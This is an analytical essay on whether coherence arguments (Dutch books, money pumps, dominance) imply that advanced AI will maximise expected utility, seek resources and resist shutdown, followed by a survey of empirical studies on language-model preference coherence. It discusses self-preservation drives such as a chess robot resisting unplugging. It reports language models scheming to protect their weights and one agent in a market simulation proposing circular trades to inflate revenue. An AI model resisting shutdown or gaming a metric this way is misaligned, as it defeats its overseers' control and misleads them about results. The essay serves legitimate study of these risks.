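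An incoherent agent can be safe from a trader who can combine only a few bets. Suppose someone tosses three coins, and she has a credence of 0.8 that the first and second landed differently, 0.8 that the second and third did, and 0.8 that the first and third did. Any two of these credences are coherent together. But at least two of the coins must match, since each can land only heads or tails, so at most two of the three claims can be true. A trader who can combine all three bets can sell her a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if it is true. She pays $2.40 in total and gets back at most $2.

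Dragonevskiy tested language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters against traders who could combine bets on two or three claims. The best combinations guaranteed a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. They relied on asking a model about a claim and its negation, or asking it the same question in different formats.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues based a standard of rationality, the *logical induction criterion*, on limited traders. It applies to an agent that posts prices every day, without end, for bets on mathematical claims, while proofs gradually settle the claims. A trader exploits the agent if his possible gains grow without limit while his possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The agent meets the criterion if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time exploits it.

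An agent can meet this criterion even if she is open to a sure loss at particular times. Suppose her prices allow a Dutch book on each of the first thousand days, and a trader makes 20 cents a day from them, or $200 in total. If her prices are good enough from then on to stop him from increasing his profit without limit, she can still meet the criterion.

She can also fail it without being open to a sure loss on any single day. Suppose that each day she prices a ticket on whether a new, very long calculation will give an even number. She always sets the price at 50 cents, and the answer, which arrives the next morning, is always even. Her prices are coherent every day, given what she knows about the logic of each claim. But a trader who buys the ticket every day is never more than 50 cents behind, and his winnings grow forever.

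The criterion sets no date by which the agent must stop losing. A trader who meets the agent early and has only a year to trade could still make a large profit, even if the agent satisfies the criterion.

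## Which cost the argument about advanced AI requires

Philosophers mostly use these costs to argue about how a rational agent should choose, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used them to predict how AI will behave. His paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) argues that systems able to improve themselves converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. *The basic AI drives* (2008) adds that almost all of them will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, developed the argument in two companion articles on Arbital, the introduction to expected utility and *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*.

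The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser incurs a certain cost (the *penalty premise*).
2. Advanced AI will not incur that cost (the *avoidance premise*).
3. So advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. So it will tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

The third line follows only if "that cost" means the same thing in both premises. The original texts use different words for it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the drives, Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing in return by its own values. Nobody else has to profit, so this is closer to a sure loss than to exploitation as defined here. Arbital calls the cost a "dominated strategy" and applies the phrase to circular trades of pizza slices, a bad bet on a coin and swaps of fruit.

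### Omohundro's derivation

An appendix to the 2007 paper tries to derive expected utility from the absence of such losses, without a list of axioms. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, summarises the derivation in two steps. First, an adversary can lead an agent with circular preferences around the circle and charge it each time, so a safe agent has no circular preferences. Second, an agent that puts the wrong price on a lottery will lose money to a bookie.

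For example, suppose an agent values A at $100 and B at nothing, but will pay $60 for an even chance of each. The bookie sells her the lottery for $60, tosses a coin, and buys back whatever she wins at her own price, $100 for A or nothing for B. He makes $10 on average, and if he repeats this often enough, he is almost certain to come out ahead.

The first step doesn't establish that the agent has a complete ranking. Smith writes "transitive (acyclic)" as though the two words meant the same, but the person who can't compare an apple with an orange has no circular preferences and still lacks a complete ranking. Thornley has criticised Omohundro for overlooking this. Without a complete ranking, the agent may have no single price for A or B, in which case the second step can't begin.

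The second step also applies to agents who have made no mistake. Suppose a woman's utility for money is its square root, and all she owns is a ticket with an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. The ticket has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain $25, so she will sell it for $30. The bookie makes $20 on average, even though she is maximising expected utility. Repeating the deal doesn't help him much, because if she had a thousand such tickets, the wins and losses would largely even out and she would ask nearly $50 for each.

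We could avoid this by stating the prices in utility instead of dollars, but then the derivation would start from the utilities it was supposed to produce. Smith notes that Omohundro's model more or less assumes money and a willingness to pay for better states, and doubts that the argument would be as strong without those assumptions. The model also assumes that the agent has a finite price for every outcome, which may be false if the agent violates continuity.

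### Trying each cost in turn

Even if this derivation fails, another result might supply the penalty premise. The table puts each cost into the argument.

| Cost | Do all agents that depart from expected utility theory incur it? | Would a capable AI avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss on bets | No, only those who bet at incoherent prices | Probably, if it has to post prices |
| Dominated option | No, and the theorem applies only to agents that already have utilities | Almost certainly, in simple cases |
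| Dominated plan | No, since an agent with preferential gaps can adopt a policy that avoids it | Probably, if it knows what is coming |
| Money pump in some possible situation | For most of the axioms, if certain principles of rationality hold | There is little reason to expect it |
| Actual exploitation | No, since somebody has to find the weakness and use it | Often, after the first losses |

De Finetti's theorem about sure losses constrains an agent's credences but not its goals. Two chess programs could agree on the probability of every outcome of every game, while one tries to win and the other tries to lose. A forecasting system could have coherent credences and no goals. So an advanced AI could avoid every Dutch book without wanting resources or objecting to being switched off.

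The avoidance premise is strongest for one-off dominated options. It is hard to imagine a capable system that wants money taking $5 when it could have $10. But Wald's theorem takes the AI's utilities as given, so it can't show that the AI has any.

Arbital tries to show more with an example about trading. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all her trades, and Arbital concludes that an agent who avoids such losses must trade as if it had such a rate.

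But Alice could also have kept her 8 apples by having no exchange rate and refusing every trade. No other result available through these three trades would have given her at least as much of both fruits. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the article that these examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and that a mathematician would not count any of them as a proof.

Thornley and Bales disagree about whether the money-pump argument for completeness works for AI. Thornley thinks that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being money-pumped by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the argument succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, whatever goes on inside it, but doesn't defend this in detail. Thornley seems to have the better case, because following the policy is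 itself a way of behaving. An agent that follows it observably avoids being money-pumped, and its choices from different menus still needn't fit any complete ranking.

### One possible situation

Gustafsson's money pumps come closest to establishing the penalty premise, because they cover every axiom except continuity without requiring a principle stronger than unexploitability. But the arguments also rely on principles of rational choice, such as Decision-Tree Separability, which would have to become claims about actual behavior to support a prediction. We would need to know that the AI does ignore options it can no longer have, whether or not it should.

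Gustafsson's argument also needs only one possible situation in which a money pump works. If the argument is used to predict how an AI will behave, the avoidance premise has to be that no money pump could work on the AI in any possible situation, including ones the AI will never meet. A company has no obvious commercial reason to protect its software in those situations, such as one where a dean has a hundred million offers ready.

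Actual exploitation gives a much better reason to change. If a trading system loses money to the same counterparty every week, somebody will probably fix it. But if the penalty is actual exploitation, the penalty premise is false, because most incoherent agents are never exploited. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 5* that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but aren't blatantly and repeatedly drained of money. An AI that limited its losses as well as people do would be under only weak pressure to become fully coherent.

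### How the argument can go wrong with true premises

The argument is invalid if the penalty premise is about money pumps and the avoidance premise is about exploitation, even though each premise is most plausible that way.

Suppose a delivery company's AI can use three roads that cost the same and take the same time. It prefers the north road to the coast road, the coast road to the hill road, and the hill road to the north road. Roadworks close one road each day, so every morning the AI picks one of the other two. It would pay a small toll to use the road it prefers, but there are no tolls.

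A money pump against this system is possible, because someone could buy the rights to all three roads and sell the system one swap after another. Yet the system never loses money to anyone, and its owners have nothing to repair. So both premises can be true of it, each in its own sense, even though its preferences are circular.

Omohundro's slides, *Coopetition in biology, economics and AI* (2009), state that an agent which isn't rational in the required sense is "vulnerable to exploitation", and then that competition pushes systems towards economic rationality. The two costs are different, because an agent can be vulnerable without ever having a competitor who exploits it.

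Omohundro saw this gap. In the talk, he says that economics and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He expects a self-improving AI to be different because it can inspect its own design and consider every possible weakness. It would then have a reason to remove them all, provided that doing so didn't take too many resources.

This step in the argument depends on how the AI regards losses that it will probably never suffer. An expected-utility maximiser would count even a tiny chance of a loss as a reason to remove a weakness. But an AI that still has the weakness isn't an expected-utility maximiser, and Armstrong and colleagues see no reason why it must treat the risk the same way. They add that it might consider becoming a maximiser dangerous. A maximiser sacrifices anything left out of its utility function for the smallest gain in what the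 function includes. A system that doesn't fully understand its own values could therefore permanently lose some of them by trying to write them down as a utility function.

The delivery AI could easily remove the circle in its preferences, for instance by ranking the roads alphabetically. It might do so if it expected tolls. If it doesn't expect them, it would gain almost nothing from the change. No theorem settles whether developers or rivals would force the change anyway, because that depends on training and markets.

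### Losses without an adversary

Defenders of the argument can fairly object that a loss doesn't require someone exploiting the agent. Arbital describes an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, because it prefers each city to the last. It ends up where it started, $150 poorer. The drivers were paid for a real service and needn't have known the agent's preferences. Arbital also notes that the agent could waste time instead of money, in which case nobody gains what it loses.

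So the cost in the argument could be an actual waste of resources, whoever benefits. This works better than actual exploitation, because an agent may often cycle through the same options even if nobody is trying to exploit it. The penalty premise still fails in general, since the agent wastes something only if it meets the options in a bad order and has to pay to switch, which never happens to the delivery AI. But the argument works quite well for an agent with circular preferences among cities and plenty of money for taxis between them.

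Yudkowsky's own conclusion is also weaker than the claim that advanced AI will be coherent. Arbital accepts that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real agent. For example, suppose a lemma helps to prove a theorem. An agent asked only about the theorem might give it a probability of 0.6. If the agent is asked how likely it is that the theorem and the lemma are both true, the question suggests a proof, and the agent might answer 0.8. The two can't be more likely to be true together than the theorem is alone, so anyone who saw both answers could point out the inconsistency.

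Yudkowsky proposes that humans won't be able to predict any large violation of this kind in advance. If we can foresee a violation, a more capable system can find it too, and if it does enough damage to be worth our attention, it is also worth the system's effort to remove. Such a system should therefore look coherent to us, even if a still more powerful observer could see that it isn't.

This version of the argument avoids several of the earlier problems. It needs no theorem that covers every axiom, and it rules out only violations that are both foreseeable and harmful. It does not rule out the delivery AI, because Arbital grants that predictable incoherences may survive if they do the agent no harm. It also allows for powerful systems that have not been thoroughly optimised, such as one that runs a known algorithm with enormous computing power and cannot modify itself. Arbital also advises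 against making a safety method depend on the assumption of coherence.

The remaining step is that if we can't predict where an AI will be incoherent, we should reason about it as if it were coherent. Arbital identifies this as a separate assumption. A similar assumption is sensible in chess, where a club player can't tell which mistake a grandmaster will make next and does well to plan as though there won't be one. But the club player also knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. Someone who faces an unfamiliar AI may have no idea what it is trying to do, and can't work that out just from the fact that it looks coherent.

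### Every way of behaving maximises something

The step from expected-utility maximisation to acquiring resources and resisting shutdown has a more serious problem. Bales describes an agent who starts with an apple and pays a penny to trade it for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. These trades don't show that her preferences are circular, because she may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

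Suppose having the right fruit at the right time is worth 10 to her, any other fruit is worth 0, and a penny is worth 1. Her three trades, at a penny each, bring her 30 − 3 = 27. If she had kept the apple, she would have had the right fruit only at the last moment, for a total of 10. Her trades maximise her utility, so stopping would leave her worse off.

We can use the same method for any agent by giving a utility of 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* claims that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, a point it connects with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. So if all we know about an AI is that its behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict that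 it will seek resources, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

The objection also affects the penalty premise. If the fruit trader values each fruit at the time she trades for it, she didn't waste her three pennies and has suffered none of the costs discussed in this debate. Defenders therefore need a further premise about what the agent values.

Gustafsson's limits on what a rational agent may care about aren't enough to support a prediction, because its premise has to be true of the AI that somebody actually builds. That AI might care about fruit at particular times just because its training happened to make it so.

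One reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the objection is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. A promising way to find that connection is to look at how complicated the utility function has to be. "Win games of chess" is short, whereas the function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch. Armstrong and colleagues say that general claims about utility maximisers hold only for agents with relatively simple goals, and Bales suggests that successful agents may favour simple functions, partly because they are easier to compute with. This seems plausible, but it is a claim about how AI systems will turn out, so it would need evidence from AI systems.

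### What the goals have to be like

Omohundro's best-known example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), shows how much depends on the content of the goals. The example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good opponents. The robot tries to stop people from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games, and nothing in its utility function counts against killing them. It has a reason to rob banks, because extra money would buy chess books and tutors. It would also resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

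The same robot could instead have a utility function that assigns 1 if it obeys the off switch today and 0 if it doesn't. It would still satisfy all four axioms, and it would let people unplug it. A third robot might maximize the number in its internal register of games won. Omohundro observes that it could increase this number without playing chess. All three robots are coherent, so coherence can't explain why only the first seeks money for tutors.

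To get Omohundro's conclusion, we have to add at least that

- the AI cares about what happens in the world over some length of time, and not just about its own next act;
- it can usually achieve more of what it wants by staying switched on and having more resources;
- nothing else it cares about, such as obedience or human life, outweighs those gains.

The AI must also expect its resistance to succeed. A chess robot might do better to cooperate if it thought its owners would dismantle it after a failed attempt to resist.

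Omohundro's remedy is largely to build systems with cooperative goals, along with laws and enforcement like those that restrain people. This fits the analysis above, because changing an AI's goals would not help if coherence alone made it dangerous.

### Starting from goals instead

The risk argument may not need coherence. Omohundro begins his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Under that definition, a robot whose goal is to win chess games has a reason to stay on, because it can't win games while switched off.

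This reasoning also applies to incoherent robots. Suppose the chess robot has circular preferences among three openings, or can't compare a win against one champion with a win against another. It still can't win if it is unplugged. To have a reason to avoid that, it needs only to prefer some chess to none and to understand what the plug does. Such an argument must show that advanced AI will have lasting goals of this sort, which is hard, but it doesn't rely on sure losses, dominated options or money pumps.

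Coherence might still help explain how an AI comes to pursue its goals so consistently. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a version of this against Shah. Grace defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If an AI already has some weak goals, and its inconsistencies waste resources it needs to achieve them, it has a reason to become more consistent. On this view, coherence arguments describe a force acting on AI systems, and its strength depends on how much their inconsistencies actually waste. The argument applies only to an AI that already has goals, because otherwise its inconsistencies waste nothing it needs.

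Completeness may matter in a more practical way. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would have a preferential gap between running for longer and shorter times, which is meant to stop it from giving things up to avoid shutdown. This plan could not work if every capable agent had to have complete preferences, but none of the costs considered here implies that they must.

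Evidence from existing AI systems is hard to use in this dispute. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, much as Omohundro's robot protects its utility function. The essay asks whether almost any mind would do this once it was clever enough, or whether the models are imitating what people have predicted and feared about AI. If they are imitating, their scheming could still be dangerous, but it would not be evidence that the costs of incoherence had caused it.

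## Whether training and competition would remove each cost

The costs of incoherence make an AI more coherent only if someone or something responds to them. Grace says the AI might reform its own preferences, its makers might redesign it or select for success, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it. Bales adds that the makers may themselves be AIs, since developers increasingly use AI to improve AI.

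Selection and competition act on losses that have already happened. If a trader could money-pump a system but none ever has, its losses are the same as those of a system that can't be pumped. Only self-reform could fix weaknesses that nobody has exploited, as Omohundro hoped it would, and the AI would need a reason to make the effort.

What people measure also matters. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market run by AI agents, two roasters had a revenue target of $20,000. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed that they sell each other their starting 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Each would book $30,000 of revenue and still have 30 kilograms of coffee. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined, but when GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they made such circular trades. An agent that cares only about revenue can do this without being inconsistent,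 and more training on the same target would encourage it.

The table ranks the four costs by how easily a developer would notice them.

| Cost | What a developer would see | Likely pressure to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeated losses to the same counterparty | Strong once the losses start |
| Sure loss | Bets that lost money and could not have won | Strong if the system trades at its own prices, otherwise slight |
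| Domination | Nothing, unless someone checks what the other options would have brought | Strong for simple choices, weak for long plans |
| Openness to a money pump | Nothing, unless someone makes the offers | Almost none |

Training a forecasting system with a proper score can push it somewhat towards coherent credences, even if it never bets. But the push may be small. Becoming coherent would lower the rain bettor's Brier penalty by only 0.02, and learning to read a barometer would probably lower it much more.

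Dominated choices are harder to notice because the system may still be making a profit. A tester can spot a single dominated choice by listing the options, but spotting a dominated plan requires working out where the other plans would have led.

Money pumps come last because usually nobody runs them. A tester could run one in a simulation and measure the loss, but a developer would first have to think the weakness worth finding. Training could then probably remove it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

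### The price of full immunity

Bales argues that avoiding incoherence often won't be worth what it takes, and begins with organisations that have survived strong competition. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each can have a consistent ranking, but the board's majority preferences run in a circle. A democracy's preferences can also run in a circle over time, if successive governments prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Boards still vote and democracies still compete with other states, so either these circles do them little harm or voting has benefits that make up for it.

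The comparison is imperfect because a developer can retrain a model, which a company can't do with its directors. But it shows that an organisation can face intense competition for a long time and remain inconsistent in this way.

Immunity to exploitation also has limited benefits, because an agent loses nothing to hypothetical exploitation and a real adversary has other methods. Bales suggests that the work of making an AI fully coherent could instead go into teaching it more about financial markets, which would protect it from better-informed investors. Developers with enough resources might do both, but resources are rarely unlimited.

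Maximizing expected utility also takes computation. The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no fact that an agent distinguishes, so calculating expected utilities exactly is intractable in general. An AI that only behaved as if it had done the calculation wouldn't obviously avoid the difficulty, because always matching the right answer would itself solve the problem. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, because an AI could use a coarser description of the world that ignores some differences, or it could approximate the best choice.

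More intelligence might even make coherence harder. Bales cites the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A creature that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent, because the number of pairs to compare rises from 45 with ten options to 499,500 with a thousand.

Bales ends with the weaker prediction that pressure will push AI towards behaving like an agent immune to exploitation. The pressure should be stronger in situations the AI is likely to meet, and strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI might therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser in most of its dealings with people and behave less consistently elsewhere. This seems right, since it ties the pressure to losses that are likely to occur.

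### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

An agent will reform itself only if it wants to. Suppose the job candidate, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, sends a representative with transitive preferences to deal with the dean. The representative prefers A to B and B to C, so he also prefers A to C. If he holds contract C, he will pay the dean to swap it for A. But the candidate prefers C to A, so the candidate has paid, through his representative, for a change he didn't want.

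In a version of Bales's example, an AI with circular preferences builds its successor. Any successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of its maker's preferences, and may spend resources on something the maker thinks is worse. Bales assumes here that the maker cares about outcomes, whichever system brings them about.

Reform has a drawback in this example, though it may still be worthwhile. The candidate could send a representative who is indifferent among the three contracts and so would never pay for a swap. In the Upfront Money Pump, this would save the candidate $20. But if the dean's only offer was to swap A for C at a small charge, the candidate would do better by going himself. So whether he should want a coherent representative depends on which offers he expects.

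Grace also asks whether incoherent agents have a stronger reason to become more coherent than to become less so. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then $1 is as good as an apple, and an apple is as good as $2, so the agent should not mind losing a dollar. But it also prefers more money to less, which implies that it should mind, and it is not obvious why this preference should override the other two attitudes.

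In practice, one preference may have more influence than the rest. Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner pays $6 for evening access that the $5 membership already included. If the program wants to save its owner money, it has a reason to change how it weighs these offers, and the owner has the same reason to change the program. Grace guesses that incoherent agents often want to reform, but leaves open whether they should by their own standards.

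Grace uses such cases against Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. An outsider could describe the assistant as wanting exactly that series of gym deals, but if it doesn't want them, its actual preferences still conflict. Similarly, a couple enjoying a quiet afternoon in a parked car may look the same from outside as a couple arguing in theirs over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The arguing couple is more likely to drive off once the argument is over.

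Grace also predicts that an agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve as it becomes more coherent. It is much less likely to end up wanting some exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to balls. It will then waste fewer balls and pursue its original aims more forcefully. Becoming coherent can therefore make goal-directed behaviour more likely even if coherence rules out no behaviour.

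This is a good answer to Shah if the agent starts with ordinary goals, and Bales's weaker conclusion is compatible with it. Grace and Bales differ mainly over how much an agent loses by being inconsistent. Grace mentions a company that is already wasting effort because it cycles through three chief executives, each of whom abandons the last one's policies. Bales's board may never vote on its three plans in a damaging order, in which case it wastes nothing and has no reason to change.

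We can't tell from either argument how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and that people still insist on the preferences in Allais's problem. AI Impacts claims only that advanced AI faces some pressure to become more coherent.

### Are more capable models more coherent?

The best-known evidence for a trend comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated the questions. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences among a quarter of all triples. The share of circular triples fell as models grew more capable, and was below 1% for the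 largest.

They also found that larger models valued a lottery closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These results bear on transitivity and, more loosely, on independence. They provide little evidence about completeness, because the models again had to pick one of the options.

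Selection on losses probably doesn't explain this trend, since inconsistent rankings of parrots presumably didn't lose anyone money. A model that understands the options better may simply give steadier answers. The trend therefore supports the prediction that capable AI will be more coherent, but doesn't show that the costs of incoherence are the cause.

Mazeika and colleagues asked only for stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. On questions mostly from Quora, more capable models again had fewer circular preferences (the correlation between capability and circularity was −0.67). Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which can by itself produce circular preferences. Excluding the models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions.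 For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable for judging whether a counterparty could exploit the model, since the counterparty could choose the order of the options. The unfiltered figures are less convincing as evidence that capable models have better-organised values.

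In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that more capable models were not clearly more coherent. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each question 20 times. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, although they ranked two versions of the same outcome correctly about 97% of the time.

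Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. With reasoning, these figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning also raised the scores of two other models but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

This test looks for one kind of circle, in which a model prefers an outcome to some alternative and an improved version of that outcome to the original, yet prefers the alternative to the improved version. The test is also very strict, since one answer in twenty can be enough to fail. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, so Mazeika and colleagues may be right that large circles become rare, even if small inconsistencies remain common.

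Models' answers to moral questions are also unstable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the choices of five models fitted a transitive ranking in 36 of 60 sets of dilemmas. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether one existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) used models' stated beliefs to separate factual mistakes from unwanted preferences, and also found that models fell short of expected-utility maximisation.

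### Several rankings in one model

An earlier test gave a more favourable result. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between simple gambles from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are now old. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 statistical tests. All 11 involved versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from one small model. At least in this case, further training did not make the models more consistent.

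But a model can pass these tests without having firm preferences. Half of them checked whether the model's majority choices fitted a ranking, and the other half checked whether its choices could have come from picking a consistent ranking at random each time. A model that tossed a coin for every choice would satisfy both conditions.

One condition can also hold without the other. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings with equal probability: A above B above C, B above C above A, or C above A above B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Every answer comes from a consistent ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle, as on Bales's board.

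Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that something like this happens in real models. They tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the circular preferences they found, even when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas, but its choices among jokes needed about three.

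A trader could still profit on average from a model like this, because it would be more likely than not to accept each swap. But a developer who looked at any one answer would see nothing wrong with it.

### Unpredictable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. Their team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a model that fails does so consistently, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They split its error into two parts:

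error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The incoherence score is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors come entirely from variance scores 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their incoherence scores fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions the scores stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

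A model can improve and still get a higher incoherence score. If the bias part of its error falls from 8 to 2 while the variance stays at 2, its total error falls from 10 to 4, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

The score also doesn't show whether a model's preferences satisfy the axioms. The delivery AI has circular preferences, but if it always chooses the same road from each pair, its choices have no variance. A model with consistent preferences can score close to 1 if it makes a different arithmetic mistake each time. So these results are evidence against the picture of an AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal through a long task, but they don't show that anyone could money-pump it.

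Reducing one kind of incoherence can even expose the other. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. If a developer similarly took the majority of many answers from the model that draws from three rankings, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A almost every time, which would make it much more predictable and much easier to exploit with a money pump.
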